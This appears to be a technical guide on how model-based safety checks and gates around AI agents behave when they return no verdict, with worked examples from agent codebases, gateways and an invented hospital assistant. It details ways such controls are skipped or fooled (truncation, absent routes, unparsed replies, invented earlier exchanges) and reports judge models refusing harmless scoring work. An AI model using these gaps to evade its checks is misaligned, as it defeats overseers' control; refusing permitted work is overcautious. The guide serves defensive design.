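# Fail-open and fail-closed behaviour in model-based safety and quality controls: how to choose it, declare it and record it

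## Controls that rely on a model, and what it means to fail open or closed

Many products built on a large language model use a second model to judge whether a user's request, a draft answer or an action the first model proposes may go ahead. A *control* is any check that a program runs on a request, an answer or a proposed action, and whose result can change what happens next. Spending limits and lists of banned words are controls. In a *model-based control*, the result comes from a machine-learning model, such as a classifier trained to recognise one kind of content or a general language model instructed to act as a judge.

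A control of this kind can misjudge the content. It can also fail to return a usable answer, because the service behind it is down, the reply arrives too late, or the calling program can't parse the reply. The program must still handle the request. The control is said to fail open if the work then goes ahead, and to fail closed if the work stops.

### Where a control sits and how its result takes effect

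Developers put controls before the main model, after it, or in front of the actions it proposes. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a control placed before the model. It checks what a programmer types to a coding assistant for passwords, personal data and confidential business information before the text reaches the assistant's model. A control placed after the main model reads the drafted answer before the user sees it, and OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* recommends that position for validating or redacting the final output.

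The remaining position is in front of a tool call, which is a model's request that the program do something, such as run a command or cancel a customer's order. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews every tool call of the company's coding agent for potentially destructive actions, such as mass deletion of files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, unless a user has fixed another setting. For many of those users, the classifier's review replaces a person's approval, which the agent requested for each file write and shell command under the older default.

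The timing of a check matters as well as its position. OpenAI lets developers finish an input check before the main model starts or run the two in parallel. Running them in parallel saves time, but the main model may have done part of its work before the check returns a result.

The judging model cannot block anything itself. It produces text or a score, and ordinary code turns that into an action. In PolicyGuard, the classifier receives a 106-line policy file as its instructions and the programmer's prompt as the text to classify. It should reply with a small object in JSON, a text format that programs can read reliably, containing a decision to allow, block or review the prompt. The surrounding program reads the decision and forwards or withholds the prompt. OpenAI's guide gives a simpler example, a customer-support assistant that should not do maths homework. A helper model fills in a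 true-or-false field. If it is true, the program triggers what OpenAI calls a tripwire, an error that halts the run before the main assistant begins.

A *verdict* is a result that the control actually reached about the content, such as allow or deny. To get one, the program has to send the content, wait, receive a reply and interpret it, and any of those steps can fail.

### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

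Most published figures about model-based controls concern wrong verdicts. Park and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 927 prompts, of which 368 contained material it should have stopped. It let 13 of those through and held back 17 of the 559 harmless ones. Results can vary a lot with the material. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable cases. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, it caught only 54% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 10% of acceptable cases.

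A *missing verdict* is a verdict that was due but that the control did not produce, because it was absent, timed out, failed or returned nothing usable. Missing verdicts are the subject here. Better training data or clearer instructions reduce wrong verdicts, but they don't help when a classifier's server is unreachable. A control can have an excellent accuracy score and still have no defined behaviour for missing verdicts.

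The PolicyGuard test shows how easily a test can obscure the difference between missing and wrong verdicts. Only 834 of the 927 replies were valid JSON. For the other 93, about 10%, the test program used a fallback method to extract a decision from the malformed text. But the system's stated rule is to block whenever a reply is not valid JSON. If the test had applied that rule, it would have produced 93 missing verdicts, about three times the 30 wrong ones. The published accuracy of 96.8% therefore applies to the classifier with the fallback, and a team that deployed it without the fallback should expect many more blocked prompts.

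A program can also replace a missing verdict with a wrong one. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a system for sorting patients by urgency. An early build fell back on a keyword matcher whenever no model was configured. On a test set in Kinyarwanda, the matcher caught a small minority of the critical cases and sent the large majority to the routine queue with a confident message. (The developers did not save the script that produced the exact rates, so they vouch only for the direction of the result.) Staff had little reason to recheck patients the system had apparently sorted. The developers removed the matcher, and now, when no model is loaded, or the model cannot classify or takes too long, the system returns an error telling staff to sort the patient by hand and writes nothing to the queue. At present it usually returns this error, because no model has yet passed the project's own acceptance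 test.

### Failing open and failing closed

A control *fails open* if it lets the work proceed when the verdict is missing, and *fails closed* if it stops the work. A *bypass* is one piece of work released without a verdict because the control failed open. If a control examines a harmful answer and approves it, that is a wrong verdict, not a bypass. Some papers use these terms differently. For example, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) calls a model's refusals "fail-open" when suppressing a single internal feature makes them collapse.

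Whether a control fails open or closed can depend on one comparison in the code. Suppose a control can answer "allow" or "deny". If no answer arrives, a program that releases work only on "allow" fails closed, while one that releases work on anything except "deny" fails open. The two programs behave identically whenever the control answers, so a test suite in which it always answers won't show the difference.

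OpenAI's homework example would fail open if its helper gave an empty answer and closed if the helper crashed. Its tripwire goes off only if the helper's field equals "true". If the helper finished without any output, the comparison would be false, as it is for a request unrelated to homework, and the request would go through. If the helper raised an error, the sample's error handler would pass the error on and the request would end. A developer who copied the sample might not notice having chosen either behaviour.

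The preference for failing closed has a long history in computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, including "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. Under this principle, designers base access on permission rather than exclusion: nobody has access until a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons, in a passage that Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles* for a computer security course. First, the designers of a large system will overlook some objects, and an overlooked object is safer if the default is no access. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in and "may go unnoticed in normal use".

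Saltzer and Schroeder's point about detection concerned design mistakes and forgotten cases, but it also applies well to a classifier that times out. Users complain when they get no answer, but not when an answer goes out unchecked, because it looks like any other. The principle had its present vocabulary by 2001, when Hal Lockhart wrote in a discussion of access rules on a mailing list of OASIS, a standards body, that "positive policies fail closed, negative policies fail open".

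MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, treats failing open as a defect. The entry, which cites Saltzer and Schroeder, covers products designed to fall back, after an error, to a state less secure than other available options. According to MITRE, designers usually do this to keep the product functioning and so hold down administration and support costs, but at the least it gives administrators a false sense of security.

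### What door locks add

Electric door locks raise the same problem, but with them stopping people is not always the safe choice. NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin for designers of research buildings, defines a fail-safe lock as one that is unlocked without power, and a fail-secure lock as one that is locked without power. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) points out that if an exterior door has a fail-safe lock, anyone can walk into the building when the power goes out. But the 2024 International Building Code requires electrified stairwell locks to release on a power failure or a fire alarm, so that people caught in the stairwell during a fire can leave it and look for another exit, according to an updated passage in iDigHardware's *Fail safe vs fail secure when and where* (2012).

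Builders avoid much of this conflict by treating entry and exit separately. NIH wants doors to biocontainment and animal research areas to be fail secure but still meet exit requirements. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's rule with an alarmed emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out of a shop at all times and lets people inside leave in an emergency. A software team can make a similar division by deciding exactly what should stop when a verdict is missing, which need not be the whole product.

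To a locksmith, "fail safe" means that a lock fails unlocked, but Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper uses it to mean that access is refused. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library, a package of ready-made checks, uses the term in the locksmith's sense. In the library's default "Fail-Safe Mode", if a check cannot run, for instance because the configuration names a model that does not exist, the program continues and the check reports that no tripwire was triggered, the same report it gives for content that passed. Developers have to switch on "Fail-Secure Mode" to get an error instead. A security engineer who learned the term from the 1975 paper could easily think the default does the opposite. "Fail open" and "fail closed" are better terms because they describe what happens to the work without implying that it is safe.

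Whether failing closed is safe depends on what a refusal does. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that Saltzer and Schroeder relied on an unstated assumption that the purpose of the system is to use information. Someone refused by such a system keeps the access they had before and is no worse off. The assumption can be false when software controls physical things. Massacci's example is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, which lost its internet connection under a flood of hostile traffic. The heaters rebooted repeatedly to try to restore the connection and eventually shut the heating down, leaving residents freezing for a week. No access check was involved, so the parallel with a silent classifier is loose, but the case shows that a system can do harm by stopping. Massacci adds that a US government catalogue of security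 measures includes an instruction for organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed, but no guidance on how to choose.

### Gates, quality checks and monitor mode

The stakes differ between controls. A *capability gate* decides whether a system may do something or release something dangerous. A *quality check* judges how good an output is, for example its accuracy, tone or readability. Products often bundle the two. OpenAI offers moderation and the detection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its restrictions) in the same library as checks for invented facts and off-topic requests. The choice between the library's two failure modes applies to the whole client, the object through which the program makes its calls. If a developer leaves that setting unchanged, the jailbreak detector and the off-topic filter behave the same way when either of them breaks.

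In *monitor mode* a control records what it would have done but blocks nothing on its verdict. Teams often run a new control this way on live traffic before they trust it to block. LiteLLM's *Quick Start*, the documentation of a gateway that routes calls to language models, calls the setting "logging_only" and has the gateway record every verdict, including those that would have blocked the call. Monitor mode resembles failing open because work gets through, but a control that fails open still blocks when it reaches a "deny". LiteLLM's documentation uses "fails" for an input scan both when the check hits an error and when it returns a verdict that would have blocked the call, so a count of these failures would mix missing verdicts with real ones.

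### An invented example: the hospital assistant

This example is invented, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic. A hospital group runs an AI assistant that handles 100,000 requests a day. It drafts discharge summaries, which give patients and their family doctors an account of the hospital stay and the next steps. It can also propose medication orders. The group uses three model-based controls on the assistant.

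| Control | Question it answers | Position | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order gate | May this medication order be submitted? | Before the tool call that submits the order | Capability gate |
| Groundedness check | Does the patient record support the summary? | After the main model | Quality check |
| Reading-level check | Can a typical patient read the summary? | After the main model | Quality check |

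Each control reaches a verdict on 99.5% of the work it should check. This share is called its *coverage*, and it does not measure how often the verdicts are right. The remaining 0.5% comes to 500 missing verdicts a day for a control that is due on every request, and 50 a day for one that is due on a tenth of requests.

If the order gate fails open, a medication order that no control has checked goes through, and the dose may be wrong. If it fails closed, a patient may wait for a drug. When the reading-level check fails, the reader gets either a summary that may be hard to read (open) or no summary (closed). The groundedness check falls between these two because, although it is defined as a quality check, an unsupported sentence about a drug allergy can injure someone.

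The group has not yet written a *failure declaration*, the statement of what a control does for each kind of missing verdict. Until it does, the way each control fails depends on how a programmer happened to write the comparison.

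## Finding every way a control can end without a verdict

The hospital group cannot write a failure declaration for its order gate until it knows how the gate can end without a verdict. The gate's code shows what happens after a timeout, but it doesn't show that a scheduled job submits orders without calling the gate. An inventory therefore has to cover both the controls and the routes work takes through the product.

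### Taking the inventory

The list of controls should come from the code and the configuration, because design documents go out of date. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 40 popular open-source agent systems for "LLM call sites", the places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. Their tools looked for code that could reach a model provider's interface and followed the helper functions that wrap such calls. Assigning the helpers to the calls they served reduced 1,226 candidates to 496 call sites.

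A call site belongs on the list of controls if the model's reply can decide whether an operation goes ahead, whatever the developers call the site. In that sample, 50 call sites used a label or a score from the model to decide what the program did next. Some controls never appear in the product's code because they run in a gateway or are configured in a cloud provider's settings. Switched-off controls belong on the list too, since colleagues may believe they still run.

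Next, the team lists the routes by which work can reach the model, the user or a tool. Besides the chat window, these may include file uploads, scheduled jobs, a streaming mode and an old version of the API that some customers still use. A grid with one row per route and one column per control shows where each control runs and where it is missing. Such gaps are common. Weng and colleagues found checks that covered only some routes in 28 of the 40 systems. In gpt-researcher, an earlier security fix had cleaned the model's text in only two of the three places where the program displays it.

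The last step is to read each control's code and write down every point at which it returns a result, including the error handlers. The team then follows each result to the action it causes, because later code may ignore it. In Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, the policy engine denied a test click in every run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision. The click could therefore go ahead even though the control had reached a verdict.

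Suppose the hospital's order gate looks like this (the code is invented, like the rest of the example):

```
def order_gate(order):
    if not settings.gate_enabled:
        return "allow"
    try:
        reply = ask_judge(order.text[:8000], timeout=3)
        return json.loads(reply)["decision"]
    except Timeout:
        return "allow"
    except Exception:
        return "deny"

if order_gate(order) != "deny":
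    submit(order)
```

The gate sends the first 8,000 characters of the order and its attached notes to a judging model, waits up to three seconds, and reads a decision from the JSON reply. The last two lines belong to the program that calls the gate.

| Event | Gate returns | Order | Did the judge reach a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answers "allow" | allow | Submitted | Yes |
| Judge answers "deny" | deny | Withheld | Yes |
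| Someone has switched the gate off | allow | Submitted | No |
| No reply within three seconds | allow | Submitted | No |
| Expired key, server fault, or a reply that is not JSON | deny | Withheld | No |
| Judge answers "unsure" | unsure | Submitted | No |
| Order and notes exceed 8,000 characters, judge answers "allow" | allow | Submitted | Only on the first 8,000 characters |

The programmer probably thought about timeouts and errors, and gave them opposite results. The "unsure" row is easier to overlook because the gate has no line for it. Its result depends on a comparison in the calling program, which someone else may have written. The return value "allow" covers four different events, and "deny" covers both a real objection and an expired key.

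### Absent controls

A control is absent if it should have examined a piece of work but never ran on it. Someone may have disabled it, defined it without attaching it to anything, or attached it to only some routes. An absent control usually produces no error, delay or log entry. Teams tend to discover the absence by comparing the grid with the traffic, or after something has gone wrong.

*Guardrail Behavior*, a page in the AISIX gateway's documentation, describes such gaps. AISIX sits between applications and model providers and runs controls, called guardrails, on the traffic. It runs none of them on its file routes. Uploaded files leave the gateway unchanged, and downloads come back as the provider stored them, even if a guardrail would have refused the same text in a chat message. Attaching a guardrail that fails closed doesn't help, because the gateway never calls it. The usage record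 for a file request has empty fields but no marker to show that the check is missing. An operator who needs to screen uploads has to do it before they reach the gateway.

An AISIX guardrail can also exist without applying to any traffic. It runs only where it is attached, for example to a model, a team or a caller's key, and having no attachments is a valid configuration. A guardrail created through the API stays unattached until a second call attaches it, although the dashboard does this automatically when the administrator picks a scope. Deleting a model or a team also deletes its attachments, so a routine clean-up can remove a guardrail's last one. The dashboard shows "Not attached" for an unattached guardrail and the gateway logs one warning, but requests go through as usual.

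A guardrail can be attached to a model and still miss some of its requests. AISIX lets operators put several models into a group and send requests to the group. If a guardrail is attached only to a member model, it checks requests addressed to that model but skips those that reach it through the group. An operator can also attach a guardrail to a pattern such as "openai/*", which covers every model whose name begins with "openai/". If a colleague later adds an entry for one of those models under its exact name, the guardrail stops checking requests for that model, and the colleague may not know that a safety control depended on the routing table.

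Upgrades can also reduce what a control scans. AISIX used to scan the reasoning text that some models produce before their answer, as an unplanned effect of how it read three kinds of response. It no longer does, so a response that it would have blocked for a match found only in that text now gets through.

Controls that apply fixed rules and use no model have the same problem. Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line. According to Google's *Policy engine* documentation, policy files placed in a project's own folder currently have no effect. Google also states that the program ignores system-wide policies if their folder fails a security check. The check is meant to stop an ordinary user from planting a policy with an administrator's authority, but if an administrator sets the wrong folder permissions, the real policies are ignored too. According to a comment in Zeph's *policy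 gate.rs*, a source file from a small agent project, the policy gate covers two ways of calling a tool, but two older ways bypass it.

A program can report a missing control if its developers plan for that case. The policy plugin of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, stays enabled when its policy file is missing so that the diagnostic command can report the problem. It also reports an unsupported rule section as invalid, because skipping the section would leave the user believing that the rule was in force.

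### Timeouts and errors

A timeout means that the program stopped waiting for the judging model. The model may be overloaded, or the text may be too long to judge in the time allowed. Timeouts therefore tend to cluster in busy hours and on long inputs, so the work that a fail-open control lets through unchecked is not a random sample of the traffic. Someone may be able to avoid the check deliberately by sending a very long request.

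Several timeouts often apply at once, and the inventory should record all of them. Suppose a control makes up to three attempts of two seconds each, while the web server in front of it cuts off any request after five seconds. If all three attempts are slow, the server ends the request during the third. The control's timeout handler never runs, so a control written to fail open stops the work instead.

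When a call ends in an error, the program receives an error response or fails to connect, and gets no judgement of the content. The timing of the errors often points to the cause. Throttling, where a provider rejects calls above an agreed rate, comes and goes with traffic. An expired key makes every call fail until someone replaces it. Server faults can be scattered or last for hours. *Guardrail Behavior* also includes operators' own scripts, which can crash, time out or return something the gateway cannot interpret as a verdict. In all these cases, a setting on the guardrail determines whether the traffic goes through.

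Retries and helper functions make errors harder to trace. A library may catch an error and return an empty string, leaving the control's error handler with nothing to catch. Weng and colleagues found much more code for recovering from bad calls than for checking the replies. They counted 479 pieces of error handling and retry logic in their sample, and 114 checks that a value in the reply belonged to a permitted set or range.

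### Replies that contain no verdict

A call can succeed technically and still produce nothing usable. The reply may be empty, cut off before the end of the JSON, or contain a value that the program does not recognise. A general language model used as a judge may also respond to a violent or sexual text with an apology and a refusal instead of a verdict. Such refusals are most likely on the material that the control exists to catch, so a program that treats them as approval will let some of that material through. Monitoring the service will not reveal these failures, because every call returned promptly and without an error.

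Weng and colleagues give an example from STORM, a program that researches a topic and drafts a Wikipedia-style article about it. Before it starts, STORM asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate. The instructions tell the model to output "Yes." if it is, and otherwise "No." followed by the number of the reason. STORM then checks only whether the reply begins with "No". If it does, STORM rejects the topic. For any other reply, the checking function returns "Approved".

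The test handles "Yes." and "No. The input violates reason 2" as the developers intended. It also approves the topic if the reply is a lower-case "no", an empty string or "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". It would reject the topic after a reply such as "None of these reasons applies", because "None" begins with the same two letters as "No". If the code raises an error, for instance because the model's service is down, an error handler shows the user a message that the topic is inappropriate, even though nothing has judged it. STORM's check thus fails closed on an error and open on an unexpected reply that doesn't begin with "No".

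A stricter test would check whether the reply matches one of the two permitted forms and treat anything else as a missing verdict. Weng and colleagues examined one fixed version of each program, and STORM's developers may have changed the test since.

### Content that the control read only in part

Sometimes the control returns a clear verdict on only part of the content. The order gate cuts the text at 8,000 characters, so the rest of a longer order gets no verdict, but the program applies the "allow" to the whole order. The reply is valid and arrives on time, so a team that checks only how the program handles replies will miss the problem. It can be found in the code that prepares the text for the judge.

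Truncation is the simplest reason a control ends without a verdict, and undecodable content is another. When the AISIX gateway receives an audio transcript containing bytes that are not valid text, it replaces them with a placeholder character and scans the result, so no guardrail has read those parts of the original. If any guardrail on the response is set to fail closed, the gateway refuses the transcript. If every guardrail that reads the response is set to fail open, the gateway sends the user the original bytes and records a bypass. For the response bodies of batch and fine-tuning jobs, however, it scans the readable text and doesn't treat the lost bytes as a failure, so they cause neither a refusal nor a bypass record.

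Content in an unfamiliar format can also pass without a verdict. On two of its routes, AISIX holds back a streamed answer while the guardrails check it piece by piece. If a piece is valid JSON but of a type AISIX does not recognise, AISIX cannot extract any text from it and passes it on unchecked. *Guardrail Behavior* describes this as deliberate, because rejecting such pieces would break correct answers.

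Operators can also have good practical reasons to narrow what a control reads. Coding assistants often resend the whole conversation with each request, so one old message that matches a rule can block every later request in the session. AISIX therefore offers a setting that checks only the messages after the model's last reply. The older messages still go to the model, on the assumption that they were checked in an earlier request. A caller who invents an earlier exchange could probably use this setting to get unchecked text to the model.

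### How an early approval disables later safeguards

Weng and colleagues use Gemini CLI's optional policy enforcer to show how one control's failure handling can defeat other controls. The enforcer is probably the context-aware security checker, which is off by default according to a copy of the settings reference on Mintlify. When the agent proposes a tool call, the enforcer prompts a model to check whether the call complies with a security policy. The model should return allow, deny or ask the user.

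The enforcer's code has six return paths, and five of them allow the call. It returns "allow" when the reply is empty, when it cannot parse the reply and when the request to the model fails. Only a reply that parses can lead to a denial. Even then, the judgement may have little basis, because if no policy exists for the tool, the enforcer has the model judge the call against an empty one.

Further along, Gemini CLI has two guards that would stop the call if a checker raised an error. They never trigger, because the enforcer catches its own failures and turns each one into an ordinary "allow", which no later part of the program can distinguish from a real verdict. An engineer who reviewed only the guards would therefore wrongly conclude that the program fails closed. If the enforcer passed the error on, the existing guards would work unchanged.

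The public record does not show a fix. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Google's announcements, covers releases from version 0.52.0 in July to version 0.64.0 on 14 October 2026, and no entry names the policy enforcer. Google has made other checks in the same program stricter. Version 0.59.0 made the workspace trust check fail closed. An earlier change, listed in changelogs-info's *gemini cli*, did the same for certain restricted shell commands when the agent runs without asking for approval and cannot parse the command. Release notes describe each change in a single line, so a fix to the enforcer could be part of a broader change. Anyone who relies on the enforcer would need to read the current code to be sure.

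### How common these gaps are

The STORM and Gemini CLI examples come from the largest available survey of the problem. Missing checks are hard to count because someone who reads the code first tends to accept its omissions as normal. Weng and colleagues therefore worked out what each call site should enforce separately from what it does enforce. They call the full set of conditions a contract, which covers the checks before the call, the instructions in the request and the checks on the reply.

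Four language-model agents did most of this work, each with access to different material. The first read the code and described what a call site had to achieve, but not how the program did it. The second saw only this description and derived the conditions the call site needed, justifying each with a concrete failure that would occur without it. The third saw only the code and extracted the conditions the program enforced. The fourth compared the two lists. Three of the human researchers reviewed some steps in full and others by sample, making 17,428 judgements. Those who reviewed the second agent's conditions had no access to the code.

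The reviewers agreed closely by the team's preferred measure, Gwet's AC1, with scores of 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The more familiar Cohen's kappa fell as low as 0.33 for one step, which was judging whether a description was free of details from the code. The researchers attribute this to a known property of kappa, which can be low when nearly every item gets the same label. But that imbalance also means the reviewers had few rejected items on which to show that they agreed.

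Of the call sites, 82% had checks in code both before and after the call. Only 26 of the 492 call sites with conditions to compare (5.3%) met their whole contract, and the median call site met a third of it. Programs usually tested whether a reply had the right form, and much less often whether its content was acceptable. A team that audits only for the presence of a check around each model call would be reassured about most of these systems despite these gaps.

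One of the ten recurring patterns in the survey is "fail-open handling", in which a program responds to an invalid reply by using a default or passing the failure on as a normal result. The researchers found 146 such gaps at 128 call sites in 30 of the 40 systems. The pattern also accounts for 57 of the 130 cases they graded as conflicting, where the code permits what the expected condition forbids.

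The 146 gaps are not all safety controls that release unchecked work, because the survey covers every kind of model call. Only 50 call sites use a label or score to steer the program, so at least 78 of the 128 must do some other job. The category also includes behaviour that is not failing open in the usual sense. One of its examples is JARVIS, an assistant that makes no tool call without a "yes" from the model, which would be failing closed for a control on tool calls.

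The researchers then judged that an attacker or a model's own mistake could exploit 23 of the 146 gaps, meaning that a harmful value could travel from the defect to code that would act on it. Enforcing the missing condition would not have affected the attack in 22 of those cases, and would have narrowed it without stopping it in the other. By comparison, 23 of the 26 exploitable gaps in which a program ran a proposed action without validating it lay on the path of an attack. On this evidence, a team worried mainly about attackers should begin by checking that each proposed action is one the model was allowed to take.

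The low figure for fail-open handling is partly due to the study's rules. The researchers excluded gaps that arise only under a non-default setting, which would rule out Gemini CLI's optional enforcer. They also excluded faults in parsing and retry code shared by many calls, and gaps whose only effect is a failed run or lower quality, so a broken quality check would not count. Most importantly, they considered harmful replies from a running model, and did not test what these programs release when the judging model is unreachable for an hour. The sample was also limited to popular open-source agents at one version each, and commercial products may handle failures better or worse.

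## Deciding whether a control should fail open or closed

Once a team knows the ways a control can end without a verdict, it must decide for each one whether the work proceeds or stops. For a quality check, the team can compare the expected loss from releasing unchecked work with the expected loss from stopping it. That comparison is too weak a basis for a capability gate, which should normally fail closed.

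### Comparing the two costs

Suppose a control returns no verdict on a piece of work. Let q be the chance that the work is bad, H the harm of releasing bad work, and B the harm of stopping good work. H and B must be in the same unit, such as money or hours of staff time.

Releasing the work does harm only if it is bad, so the expected cost is qH. Stopping it causes a loss only if it is good, so the expected cost is (1 − q)B. Failing closed is the cheaper choice when

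qH > (1 − q)B

Adding qB to both sides gives q(B + H) > B, which is the same as

q > B / (B + H)

Suppose q is 0.2% for both the hospital's order gate and the reading-level check. If a dangerous order does 1,000 times as much harm as delaying a good one, H = 1,000B and the threshold on the right-hand side is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Since q is higher than that, the gate should fail closed. Releasing an unchecked order does 2B of harm on average, while stopping it does 0.998B. If sending a hard-to-read summary is only twice as bad as withholding a readable one, the threshold for the reading-level check is one third. Since q is far below that, the check should fail open. Releasing an unchecked summary does 0.004B of harm on average, while stopping it does 0.998B.

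Failing closed is the better choice only when the harm is very large, because most unchecked work is good. If a control has 500 missing verdicts a day and q is 0.2%, one piece of unchecked work is bad and 499 are good. The two choices are then equally bad when H is 499 times B. A team therefore seldom needs exact figures. In this example, the control should fail open if everyone involved puts H below 50B, and fail closed if everyone puts it above 5,000B.

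The share of work that the control denies on a normal day is a poor estimate of q, because it includes false alarms. In the test by Park and colleagues, PolicyGuard wrongly stopped about 3% of the harmless prompts. If only 0.2% of a company's prompts were sensitive, a classifier with the same error rates would stop about 3.2% of all prompts, sixteen times the true share. Someone has to read a sample of the denied work to find out how much of it was really bad.

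### Which work ends up unchecked

The rule needs the rate of bad work among the cases with no verdict, and this can differ from the ordinary rate, p. If m_bad and m_good are the shares of bad and good work that end without a verdict, then

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × m_bad / m_good

If p is 0.2% and bad work is ten times as likely as good work to lose its verdict, q is about 2%. The break-even value of H then falls from 499B to about 50B, so a check that seemed safe to fail open may have to fail closed. In a complete outage, all work loses its verdict, so the ratio is 1 and q equals p unless people change what they send. This selection effect matters most in small, scattered failures, which teams are most likely to ignore.

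Length is one reason to expect that missing verdicts are not a random sample. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, a 2026 study of multi-agent pipelines, found a correlation of 0.87 between the length of the models' output and run time. It recorded no timeouts, so it supports the claim that longer work takes longer, but not that longer work times out more often. Many judging models write just one word, so the length of the input matters more for them. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production control of this type, which spends most of its time reading the prompt. Fixed instructions make up about 93% of what it reads, so ordinary differences in length should have little effect on its speed. But the control also has a length cap, and it rejects longer prompts, 2.1% of those in production, without passing them to the model. The verdicts missing for this reason are therefore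 all for long prompts.

A length cap can also affect some users more than others. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and non-English text usually needs more of them. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested models on prompts containing many items at once. Inputs too long for the model appeared mainly above 200 items, and mostly in a task with non-English text. If the hospital caps the length of its judge's input, notes in languages other than English will probably reach the cap sooner. This raises q only if the longer work is also more often bad, which may be true of medication orders because an order with many drugs has more places for a mistake.

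Refusals by the judging model are a second reason. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used Claude to score answers from a Portuguese-language model they had built. Claude refused to score any answer to two of the six safety questions. The API returned these refusals as successful responses, and the reporting code averaged the scores for the other four questions. The researchers found the same gap in all eight of the project's earlier score files.

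*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured refusals across 25 judging models. One task asked which of two passages better answered a query about Covid-19. Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of these requests and returned unusable text on a further 22.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and the other judges refused none. The researchers write that the missing verdicts are "not missing at random". Choosing the more relevant passage is harmless, so the subject seems to have triggered these refusals, rather than any danger in the request. In a hospital, similar refusals could leave many harmless summaries without verdicts, which would lower q.

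Judges can also fail on difficult text without refusing. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research prompts, one judge labelled 58.1% of the answers "non_responsive", while two others gave that label to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same answers. The researchers read the affected answers, found long technical text, and concluded that the judge had failed.

Someone who would gain from an unchecked release may also try to make the check fail, so past traffic can understate q. None of these studies measured q itself. A team can estimate it by having people review a sample of the work that ended without a verdict. The team should sample timeouts, refusals and outages separately, because q may differ between them.

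### Why capability gates need a stricter default

The cost rule works best when losses are moderate, frequent enough to estimate, and likely to average out over many cases. A capability gate often guards against something that has never happened in the product, so the team has no record from which to estimate q or H. At q = 0.2%, the gate should fail open if the team guesses that H = 100B and fail closed if it guesses that H = 10,000B. Two careful people could easily differ by that much about a rare disaster. If the harm has no clear upper limit, the threshold approaches zero and almost any q justifies failing closed.

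It also matters whether a mistake can be reversed. If the gate wrongly holds an order, the hospital can submit it an hour later, but nobody can take back a drug that a patient has already received. When the estimates turn out to be wrong, a team can usually reverse a decision to close the gate, with known consequences, but may be unable to reverse a decision to open it.

Another argument for failing closed doesn't depend on estimates. The hospital gives the assistant no general permission to submit medication orders. Each "allow" from the gate permits one order, so if the gate reaches no verdict, the order has no permission. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's default applied to an action. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, describes a similar arrangement in which a hazardous operation needs a permit, and a fail-safe system withdraws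 that permit when a required protection becomes unavailable. If the permit remained, the facility might keep running without anyone noticing that the protection was gone, and a gate that fails open creates the same risk in software.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the same default for whole models. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The developer has to show that release is acceptable, and an unfinished assessment doesn't count as approval.

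PolicyGuard applies the default to single prompts. It blocks a prompt under four conditions:

- The classifier does not respond in time. The default limit is ten seconds.
- The reply is not valid JSON, or it contains no recognised decision.
- The call fails because of a network fault, an authentication error or an unavailable service.
- The decision has a value that the program does not recognise.

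Park and colleagues justify this by arguing that a missed detection exposes data irreversibly, while a false alarm merely inconveniences the programmer. They compare H with B and leave out q, but for a live production password, a leak is plausibly more than 499 times as bad as a blocked prompt. All four conditions apply only if the program tried to call the classifier, so they don't help where the control is absent.

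The stated rule causes more inconvenience the more often the classifier fails. Timeouts should be rare, since 95% of the replies in the test arrived within about 2.4 seconds. Malformed replies were more common, at about 10%. If these fell evenly on harmless and sensitive prompts, the stated rule would have blocked about 71 of the 559 harmless prompts, compared with 17 in the published result. The researchers also tried the same policy with Ministral 8B, a smaller model that returned valid JSON every time. It blocked about 35 harmless prompts but missed about 38 sensitive ones, while the main classifier would have missed about 12 under the stated rule. A team that fails closed therefore has to count malformed replies as well as errors of judgement when it chooses a classifier.

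Failing closed also requires that no other part of the program can perform the action when the gate is down. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, warns developers not to let a controller execute the model's raw command when the component that authorises commands has crashed. It acknowledges that failing closed can reduce availability, and it allows a few pre-authorised emergency actions, such as stopping motion.

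### The case for failing open

For a programmer whose prompt is blocked, B may be a few minutes of annoyance. In other products, stopping the work can injure someone. A patient in severe pain may have to wait for a drug, or a family doctor who never receives the discharge summary may renew a prescription that the hospital stopped because it was harming the patient. Safety measures can also turn away people who badly need an answer. Menezes and colleagues found that an intermediate version of their model wrongly refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis. Those refusals came from the model itself, but a control that fails closed would turn the same people away whenever its judge was unavailable.

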